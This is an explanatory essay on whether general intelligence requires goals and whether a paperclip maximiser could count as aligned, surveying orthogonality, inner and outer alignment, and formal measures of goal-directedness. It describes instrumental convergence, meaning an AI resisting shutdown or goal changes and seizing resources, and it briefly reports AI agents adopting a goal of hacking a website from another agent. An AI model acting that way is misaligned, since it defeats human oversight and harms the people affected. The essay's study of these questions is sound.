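# Whether general intelligence requires goals, and whether a paperclip maximiser could count as aligned

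## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, at about the human level or above. People who write about the dangers of such a machine usually picture it as having a goal, and picture the danger as its having the wrong one. Alignment is the word for avoiding this: an AI system is aligned when its behaviour fits some target, which might be an instruction, an intention, a person's interests or a set of moral values. (People disagree about which of these targets the word implies, and a good deal turns on that later.)

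Put general intelligence, goals and alignment together and a short argument suggests itself:

1. Anything generally intelligent has goals.
2. A system is aligned if it pursues the goal that its makers meant it to have.
3. So an aligned AGI is possible, and a machine that somebody deliberately built to maximise the number of paperclips, at any cost, would be one.

The conclusion sounds wrong because the paperclip machine is the field's standard example of a misaligned AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably invented the example. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a record of his podcast conversation with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, he described narrow alignment (cure Alzheimer's disease without destroying the rest of the world) and ambitious alignment (bring about a happy intergalactic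 civilisation). In both cases, he said, the point is to have the AI do that thing "rather than making a lot of paperclips".

The argument also has a gap. Premise 1 implies that every AGI has some goal, but the conclusion requires an AGI with the particular goal its makers chose, even if that goal is as pointless as making paperclips. If one such AGI could exist, an aligned AGI would be possible even if other AGIs had no goals. So the conclusion depends less on premise 1 than it first appears to. Premise 1 mainly makes premise 2 applicable to every AGI, since a system without a goal cannot pursue the intended one.

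Both sides of the debate over premise 1 cite humans as evidence. Humans are the main example of natural general intelligence, and they obviously pursue things. One contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion of *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI* counts humans as general intelligences because a person can take almost any goal you specify and very often steer the future closer to it. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that human goals often change, that people often welcome the change, and that none of this stopped human capabilities from quickly surpassing those of other apes, and asks, "Why can't AGI be like me?" The two observations are compatible, because a creature that can take up any goal need not have a permanent one, and nostalgebraist rejects only the need for a permanent one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom,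 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), also thought that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal.

### General intelligence, goals and optimisers

Breadth makes intelligence general. Yudkowsky told Harris that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. He treats generality as a matter of degree and learning as the key to it. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, could learn only the board game Go. Its successor AlphaZero used the same architecture to learn chess as well, so it was more general, though still far from the human range. Definitions differ on whether general intelligence includes having goals, which is partly why premise 1 can look obvious to some readers and false to others.

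Goals come in chains. In an example from Yudkowsky that nostalgebraist quotes, a chess player makes a move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and wins the tournament to get prize money, which will pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. If the player wants the prize money only to rent the car, the money is an *instrumental goal*. A *final goal* is something the player wants for its own sake, and it ends the chain.

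An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the options that score highest by some criterion. Yudkowsky describes optimisation as steering the future towards outcomes that rank higher in a preference ordering, and says that only natural selection rivals humans at doing this across many domains. Natural selection has no mind, so calling a system an optimiser does not settle whether it contains anything like a goal.

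A *paperclip maximiser* is an optimiser with a very simple criterion. The definition that Yudkowsky gives in *Paperclip maximizer* uses a utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. If paperclip $i$ lasts for $t_i$ seconds, the utility of a whole history of the universe is proportional to

$$U=\sum_i t_i$$

and the machine chooses whichever action it expects to make $U$ largest. It need not be a perfect calculator. All the definition requires is that, when it has evaluated two actions, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips.

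### Two versions of the paperclip story

In the best-known version of the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, a factory owner puts an AI in charge and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. The AI takes the order literally and, because nobody told it to stop at any point or to spare anything, turns the planet into paperclips.

The paperclip maximiser closely follows an example in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the AI that runs a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and turns the Earth, and later much of the observable universe, into paperclips. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom similarly described giving an AI an explicit goal. The Rhizome essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* traces an online game to the same passage in the book. In retellings, people still give the AI its goal on purpose. In *The Evolutionary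 Origin of Values* (2026), for example, "we program" a superintelligent AI to optimise paperclip production.

The factory is a later addition, though. Bostrom first published the paperclip example in the 2003 paper, which mentions no owner and no order. He imagines a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. He says this could happen if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", which is different from the system carrying out a request too faithfully.

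Yudkowsky tells a different story. As he recalled it to Harris, somebody had argued that humans should not stand in the way of things smarter than themselves, because whatever such minds created would be very worthwhile. He answered that he expected a mind with a more or less random utility function, whose maximum might happen to be "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip". Nobody in this version asks for paperclips, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody at a serious laboratory would be foolish enough to. The researchers want the machine to have a sensible goal, but they lack a technique for giving it that goal and no other.

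A reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* quotes a longer sketch by Yudkowsky of how this could happen. A team trains its research AI, perhaps just to obey human orders safely, and the AI seems to be learning to do so. Its preferences are hard to read because they are encoded in neural networks that act on a picture of the world built by other neural networks. The programmers find and remove several bad goals but miss one. The missed goal developed from the team's training signal, but the best way to satisfy it in the wider world is something nobody wanted, such as making vast numbers of tiny paperclip-shaped structures. Yudkowsky calls the factory story a distortion of this scenario.

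*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, uses the field's usual labels for the two readings. *Outer alignment* fails when people give the AI the wrong goal, and *inner alignment* fails when they aim at one goal but the AI's internal processes settle on another. Replacing "paperclip" with "squiggle" in the title makes readers less likely to think of stationery and factories.

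The record suggests, but doesn't settle, that Yudkowsky thought of the paperclip maximiser first. An older version of the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom's 2003 paper, while the current version credits a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list. In a message to that list dated 11 March 2003, he wrote of hostile AIs devoted to manufacturing endless paperclips. Yudkowsky told Harris that as far as he knew he was the originator, but that it "could still be Bostrom". His explanation of the molecular shapes in that conversation is a recollection from some fifteen years later, so it is good evidence of what he now takes the lesson to be, but weaker evidence of how the first readers understood it.

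How the machine got its goal matters more to the argument in premises than who gets the credit. A machine that acquired its goal by accident in training fails premise 2 outright, because its makers meant it to have a different goal. The factory machine is a harder case because it pursues the goal in its instructions, but the owner presumably wanted a productive factory that left the planet intact. The machine in line 3 differs from both because its maker really does want paperclips at any cost, and the machine pursues that goal.

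### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a brilliant machine could in principle pursue a goal as silly as making paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that an agent could have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent it was. On a graph with these two axes, each point stands for a possible agent.

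Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, not wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having. The "more or less" in his thesis covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may have too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be very hard in practice. The thesis therefore fills only part of the gap in the argument, because it allows for an AGI that pursues paperclips but leaves open whether anyone could deliberately build one.

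*Orthogonality Thesis*, by Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal an agent could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, so he reasons that a machine that pursued them unpaid would have no special trouble either. He means the thesis as a claim that could turn out false, and philosophers have disputed it.

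Bostrom and Yudkowsky both describe which goals an intelligent agent *could* have. The claim, in Yudkowsky's phrase, is that "there exists at least one possible agent" of the relevant kind. It does not follow that every intelligent system has a goal. A system with no final goal cannot be plotted on Bostrom's graph, and its existence would not count against the thesis. Orthogonality therefore gives premise 1 no support, although people sometimes cite it as though it showed that an AGI must maximise something.

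### Why different goals can favour the same means

Suppose one machine has the final goal of making paperclips and another the final goal of calculating digits of pi. Much the same plans would serve both, a pattern Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*. Neither machine can pursue its goal once it is switched off, so each has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. Each also has a reason to resist changes to its final goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips or calculate fewer digits. Greater intelligence, better technology and more matter and energy would help either of them. Even a modest goal may not remove the incentive to gather resources. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it valued. The argument assumes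 an agent that already has a final goal, and Bostrom presents the pattern as a tendency across a wide range of goals and situations, with exceptions. A machine with poor technology or strong rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding. Others may also be able to set up incentives that make cooperation the best way for a machine to achieve its goal, but only for as long as those incentives last.

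### Three kinds of claim

The claim that anything generally intelligent has goals can be true by definition, true by necessity, or true only of the systems that people are likely to build. Rohin Shah (2018) distinguishes these in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He asks whether we can infer that an agent is goal-directed from knowing only that it is intelligent. He treats whether humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question. He adds that anyone who refuses to call a goalless system intelligent, however much it knows, seems to have included goals in the definition of intelligence.

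Many people include goals in the definition of intelligence. Harris proposed to Yudkowsky that intelligence is the ability to meet goals across a diverse range of environments, and concluded that goal-directed behaviour is implicit in the definition. Stephen Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* is an early source for instrumental convergence, went further. In a passage that Shah quotes, he defines an "artificial intelligence" as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. If intelligence is defined this way, no experiment could refute premise 1, but we also can't learn anything about machines from it. A system without goals that proved theorems and designed medicines would need a different name, but it could still do both.

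A claim of necessity is more ambitious. Someone who makes it defines intelligence without mentioning goals, for example as the ability to solve many kinds of problem, and then claims that nothing could have that ability without also having goals. A single possible system with the ability but no goals would refute this, even if the system were useless. Shah describes one that knows how the world will develop and how to intervene to bring about different outcomes, but ignores this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build it. A defender of necessity can still make the weaker claim that no system small enough to run on a real computer could solve hard problems without pursuing goals, which Shah's example does not address.

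Claims about what people will probably build depend on training methods, what customers pay for and what designers think wise. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a practical reason to build machines with a clearly identified top goal: a superintelligence with such a goal would have a reason not to change it, so a friendly one could be relied on to stay friendly. *AGI safety from first principles* is more cautious, saying it is not yet clear that AGIs will be agents that pursue large-scale goals even to extreme outcomes. Because claims about likelihood allow for odd counterexamples, they cannot support the "anything" in premise 1. If AGIs turn out to have goals mainly because people find it useful to build them that way, then people could build them differently, with some loss of usefulness.

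## What it is for a system to have a goal

Premise 1 might be a definition, a claim of necessity or a forecast about what people will build, but in each case whether it is true depends on what counts as having a goal. In one sense of the word, every AGI has a goal, and so does every rock. In stricter senses, a person saving for a house has a goal but a rock doesn't, and the premise could be false.

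### The weak sense

A system has a goal in the *weak sense* if somebody can describe its behaviour as maximising something, whatever goes on inside it. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives a construction that makes this possible for any system at all. Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let $a$ be an action. The system's *policy* is the rule that fixes which action it takes after each history. Now define a utility function by copying the policy:

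$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system earns one point at every step, the most it could earn, and a policy that ever did anything else would earn less. So the system maximises $U$.

Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches. Its policy is to twitch regardless of what has happened, so $U$ is 1 for twitching and 0 for any other action. Over a thousand steps the robot scores 1,000, the highest possible total, so it formally counts as a perfect maximiser of $U$. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and for one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions.

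Writing down $U$ requires already knowing everything the robot will do, so $U$ doesn't help predict what the robot will do. "Every AGI has goals" is therefore true in the weak sense but uninformative, because every system has goals in that sense, whether or not it is intelligent.

Nothing alarming follows from it either. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to stop people switching it off, but the twitching robot does not, because it would have to stop twitching to fight them, and fighting earns nothing under $U$. Mistakes in $U$ can also be harmless. Shah imagines a utility function that wrongly gives a 1 to some history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, an error that would at worst lead to a stubbed toe.

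Shah was answering people who infer goals from theorems about consistent choice. He considers a defence of this inference, which defines a system's preferences as whatever it would choose if it had plenty of time to think. But you can also ask what a thermostat or a rock would choose. If you reply that a rock can't choose, you need an account of choosing that covers an AI and excludes the rock, and the utility function doesn't include one.

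### Goals that explain behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you predict its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you might predict from this stance that a chess computer will leave your knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would lose it a rook.

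Dennett then considers the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance predicts that it will stay put, and it does. If this makes the lectern an agent, he says, then anything is one. He answers that the stance doesn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't already predict. We knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, just as Shah chose $U$ to fit the twitching. In chess, the stance does help us predict moves. A typical position offers many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest.

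Dennett's test is thus a comparison. A goal has to predict a system's behaviour better than the alternatives do, or at least more cheaply. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They treat a *device* as a system that one describes by its reactions (if you see this, do that) and an *agent* as a system that one describes by the function it optimises. An observer starts out undecided between the two descriptions, watches a sequence of actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

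$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together gave those actions in advance, and $M_d$ is the probability that the device descriptions together gave them.

Orseau and his co-authors tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about $10^{14}$ different sets of reactions. An agent heads for one of the four balloons but may make mistakes. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's behaviour under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

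| What the triangle does | Surprise, as a device | Surprise, as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

A gap of about 7, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of roughly a thousand to one. The odds in favour of an agent are even higher for the clumsy trip to the blue balloon, because that balloon is hard to reach and a system with only simple reactions would be very unlikely to wander there. So a system can be recognised as pursuing a goal even if it pursues it badly.

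This also explains what is wrong with the twitching robot's goal. $U$ amounts to "twitch", which is about as simple as a goal can get, but "it always twitches" is an equally short description that mentions no goal. Attributing the goal to the robot therefore doesn't improve the description.

### Changing the means

Assuming that a system has a goal can predict its behaviour well even when that behaviour is optimal only by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its position is optimal for stopping the water, but the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would adjust if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy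 if its actions had different effects. It criticises Orseau's method for looking only at what a system actually does, because the method could then classify an accidentally optimal object like the rock as an agent.

Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can choose left or right. With probability 0.75 it goes where it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

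$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the new ice, will start choosing left in order to end up on the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right will go on choosing right. On the original ice nobody could have told these two mice apart.

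In the *strong sense* of "goal", which combines these ideas, a system has a goal if it represents some outcome and its pursuit of that outcome explains its choices, so that it changes its means when circumstances change. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which such goals explain a system's behaviour.

Representation is the hardest of these conditions to check, though some designs make it easy. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that store beliefs about the state of the world separately from preferences about what they will observe, and choose actions by combining the two. Anyone can find such an agent's goals by looking up its preferences. A trained neural network has no labelled store of preferences, so people mostly infer its goals from its behaviour.

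Richard Ngo, whose definition Kenton and colleagues include in their survey, sets a higher standard than any of these. His goal-directed system has six traits:

- *self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- *planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- *consequentialism*: it ranks those courses of action by their outcomes;
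- *scale*: effects that are far away or far in the future influence its choice;
- *coherence*: its parts all work towards the plan it judges best;
- *flexibility*: it revises the plan when things change.

All six traits come in degrees, and a system might have a lot of one and little of another. The mouse on ice shows flexibility and a modest kind of consequentialism. A paperclip maximiser that converts the observable universe needs all six, especially scale. So even if AGIs must have goals in the sense that mice do, it doesn't follow that they must have goals like a paperclip maximiser's.

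### Putting a number on it

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so it is natural to try to measure it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, their definition is

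$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains hypothetical agents that pursue $U$ at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. Each agent behaves as randomly as its average utility allows, which minimises extra assumptions about its behaviour. The formula takes the score of the agent that best predicts the real system and subtracts the score of guessing every decision at random. The difference measures how much better we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it pursues $U$ than by guessing at random.

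MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, this time without ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step. Each imaginary cheese-seeker steps towards the cheese with some probability $q$, whichever side it is on.

Take a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, regardless of the side. The best predictor has $q=0.8$. A blind guess between two options scores $\log_2\frac12=-1$, and subtracting it adds 1:

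$$0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2+1\approx 0.28\text{ bits}$$

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is the same amount in different units. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best predictor has $q=1$ and predicts every step with certainty, so the score is $0+1=1$ bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

Now take a mouse that always turns left. It is as predictable as the perfect mouse, and it gets the cheese half the time. But a predictor who thinks only about cheese sees it step towards the cheese on half the trials and away on the other half, so the score is the largest value of

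$$\tfrac12\log_2 q+\tfrac12\log_2(1-q)+1$$

The largest value comes at $q=\frac12$, and it is 0. So the definition gives the answer one would hope for: the left-turning mouse has regular habits but shows no sign of pursuing cheese. (A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 1 bit, because the definition allows for imaginary pursuers who do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.)

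They prove some properties that a measure like this ought to have. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, random behaviour scores 0, and any system scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. In a small experiment on a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, they also enlarged the area that counted as the goal. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it, and an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the gowas a single square, 16.8 when it was three squares and 18.9 when it was four.

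One of their theorems matters for the distinction between final and instrumental goals. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. For example, a system that aims at an outcome next week, and can affect it only through what happens tomorrow, will appear to aim at tomorrow's outcome as well. A tester therefore needn't wait until next week, but a high score for tomorrow's outcome can't show whether it is a final goal or only an instrumental one.

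A more basic limitation is that the score depends on which outcomes one chooses to test. The left-turning mouse scores 0 for cheese but would score a full bit for "ends up on the left". With rich enough utility functions over a system's own actions, every system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over outcomes in the world, excluding the system's own actions. The twitching robot then scores 0 for anything its twitching cannot affect.

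The measure also covers only the situations in which it is run. A mouse with a reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese scores the same 1 bit as a mouse that would find another route if you blocked the first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the measure on deliberately altered situations, as Kenton's definition requires. An AI system's good behaviour may also serve a hidden aim, which is why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls behavioural success an increasingly weak signal of alignment.

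### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Some philosophers think that no improvement to the measure would make it objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse example, and some are much stronger than others.

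If the cheese is removed from the grid, for instance, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks just like one that is wandering about. All mice then score 0, which Rajcic and Søgaard point out is also the highest score available. This is a minor problem for the measure, because a score of 0 means that this grid provides no evidence of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can test for it by putting cheese back in the grid.

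In another example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do and whether it is bluffing, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that interact with people and each other, but it doesn't show that there is nothing objective to measure, since many objective quantities are too hard to compute.

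Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to a thousand small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so a goal produces no distinctive pattern in the weights. The result is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so they hardly had goals in the strong sense, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the program they used to identify the tasks may have been the wrong tool.

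Their point about granularity is much better. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand. But they can never separate every possible goal, because someone can always add another clause to the goal's description.

One answer is that ordinary concepts remain useful without a definition that settles every conceivable case. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), protested against the "unjustified destruction" of concepts like belief by people who demand such a definition. He thought these concepts have meaning only within approximate theories. This seems right for mice, where "it wants cheese" is good enough, but it is less reassuring for powerful AI. In Yudkowsky's version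 of the paperclip story, the disaster happens because two goals fit the machine's behaviour equally well in training but imply different behaviour later. Fine distinctions between candidate goals matter there, and neither McCarthy's reply nor MEG provides a way to draw them from the training behaviour alone.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the objection. It argues that, for nearly all systems, whether the system meaningfully has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that measures like MEG make the interpretation explicit, as a list of candidate objectives, and are calculated relative to that list. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference and can still be measured.

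Dennett answered a similar worry in 1981, that goals are only a convenience for observers who can't predict behaviour from physics. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do, particle by particle, without thinking about beliefs or desires. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers. But indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Dennett argues that Martians who miss this have missed a real pattern in the world. In his view, an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is a matter of objective fact.

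Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures a system's goal-directedness in all respects. But there may still be a fact about how well a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour over a particular range of situations, and that is enough for evidence to bear on premise 1. Rajcic and Søgaard also don't object to using measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The mathematics is unfinished, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field still needs.

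### A thermostat

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer. Orseau and colleagues place it on the borderline between device and agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

MEG is a more lenient measure. Suppose that the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and that the thermostat always chooses correctly between on and off. This case has the same formal structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so the thermostat scores 1 bit.

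Kenton's test gives a different result. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold and make the room colder, because it can't change its means. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. In their view, simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

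In the strong sense, the thermostat on its own has no goal. Dennett argues that the same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. He suggests that as the thermostat gains an eye that can spot shivering people and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the weather-stripping on the doors, it becomes harder to describe it as doing anything except keeping a room warm.

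### A chess program

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that chess programs do not try to win, although they beat every human player and it seems natural to describe them that way. A chess bot does not react when its opponent makes an illegal move. It doesn't set traps for weak players or look for more games so that it can win more often. After training, it gets no reward for winning. The post accepts that the bot optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. But many utility functions agree with "win" when only legal moves are considered. Very few of them would still look like trying to win in the wider world, and nothing in the training selects for those few.

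The point about rewards is the weakest of these, since a goal in the strong sense is an outcome that explains a system's choices, and a system can have one without being rewarded at the time. The argument about utility functions is sound, and it is the granularity problem in another setting. But it shows only that the bot has no goal about the wider world, and the bot may still have a goal about the board.

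In the comments on the post, a member of MIRI's staff replied that the argument conflates generality with the pursuit of goals. Chess systems, the staff member wrote, are safe because they can only output chess moves, not because they lack a goal. When pressed, the poster offered two definitions. Under the stricter one, a system is goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description, and "trying to win" no longer describes the chess bot well once one counts all the real-world ways of winning that it ignores. Under the looser one, a system is oriented towards a goal if it moves towards it more than away from it. The chess bot then qualifies, but so does almost anything useful.

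The two sides largely agree about what chess programs do, but disagree about how much of the world a goal has to cover. The definitions of Dennett and Kenton set no minimum. How the program works matters more. One kind of program searches through possible continuations and selects those that lead to a win. If its copy of the rules is changed so that knights move differently, it will find different moves that lead to a win. Such a program represents an outcome and changes its means of reaching it, so it has a goal in the strong sense, even though that goal concerns only the chessboard.

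Another kind of program is a trained network that chooses a move without searching. Orseau and colleagues discuss one from AlphaGo, which played Go well on its own. They think it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues generally would not count a trained network as an agent once its weights are fixed, since it would carry on as before if its moves began to have different effects. As with the thermostat, they would count the whole training process instead. So by Kenton's test the network has no goal, even though it might play as well as a program that searches, which has a goal in the strong sense.

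### A system with a new goal for each task

Many AI systems get their goals from outside. A user types an instruction, the system works on it, and the next user asks for something else. An *assigned goal* is a goal of this kind, which the system is given with a task and has only until the task ends.

A system can have a goal that someone else gave it, because where a goal came from is separate from whether it now explains the system's behaviour. A courier, for example, can have the goal of delivering a parcel without any personal interest in it. *Math for AI safety* describes the view that an assigned goal belongs to the user, and that the software has none, as an old reflex. It argues that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who gave the instruction asks what the agent was trying to do. It adds that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website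 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that they got this goal from another AI agent. In such a case, there may be no human whose goal it was.

Assigned goals are easy to miss when measuring goal-directedness. Suppose the mouse is now told before each trial either to get the cheese or to avoid it, with equal probability, and always obeys. It reaches the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 if the target is cheese alone, just like the mouse that always turns left. But it scores a full bit if the target is "the outcome that fits the instruction". MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that the goal-directedness of such systems can be fully measured only when the target includes the instruction.

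In a related result from Orseau and colleagues' grid, the triangle abandoned one balloon halfway and made for another. The surprise was 92.1 under a model with a single fixed goal, worse than the 64.5 under the device model. Allowing for occasional changes of goal reduced it to 30.3. So a system can change its goals and still be an agent, as long as the changes are rare enough for each goal to explain a stretch of behaviour.

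A system with assigned goals can have a goal in the strong sense while it works on a task. For example, if it is booking a flight and the first one is full, it looks for another. Between tasks it may have no goal. Such a system might instead have a permanent goal of doing whatever people tell it. That would give it a reason to seek out more instructions and to make sure that nobody switched it off before they arrived. If it does neither, even when it easily could, then saying that it wants to follow instructions predicts nothing more than saying that it follows them.

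If AGI turned out to be like this, premise 1 would be true of it during each task, when it had a goal in the strong sense. But premise 1 would be false if it meant that every AGI keeps the same *final* goal from one task to the next, as the paperclip maximiser does.

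## Definitions of general intelligence, with and without goals

Whether every AGI has goals depends on the definitions of both "general intelligence" and "goal". Only some researchers mention goals when they define intelligence. A few people insist that a generally intelligent being must also be able to question its goals.

Two imaginary machines illustrate the differences. The first is an *oracle*, Armstrong's term in *General Purpose Intelligence* for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Suppose that this oracle acts only when someone asks it a question, and stops once it has answered. The second is the paperclip maximiser, which does many things without being asked, all to make more paperclips.

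### Definitions that mention goals

McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational part" presumably excludes strength, money and luck. Having the ability to achieve a goal doesn't require having the goal. A locksmith is able to open your front door whether or not anyone wants it open. By McCarthy's definition, the oracle is highly intelligent even if it has no goals, because it can work out how to achieve almost any goal a questioner has.

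According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton built on this definition by asking how anyone can tell whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He adopted Dennett's answer, that it depends on whether describing the thermostat that way is useful.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses a stricter definition, which requires an artificial intelligence to have "goals which it tries to accomplish". In a lecture recorded in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all of them were subject to the same pressures. He predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess-playing system would break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro's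 definition clearly includes the paperclip maximiser, but it includes the oracle only if answering questions is a goal that the oracle tries to accomplish.
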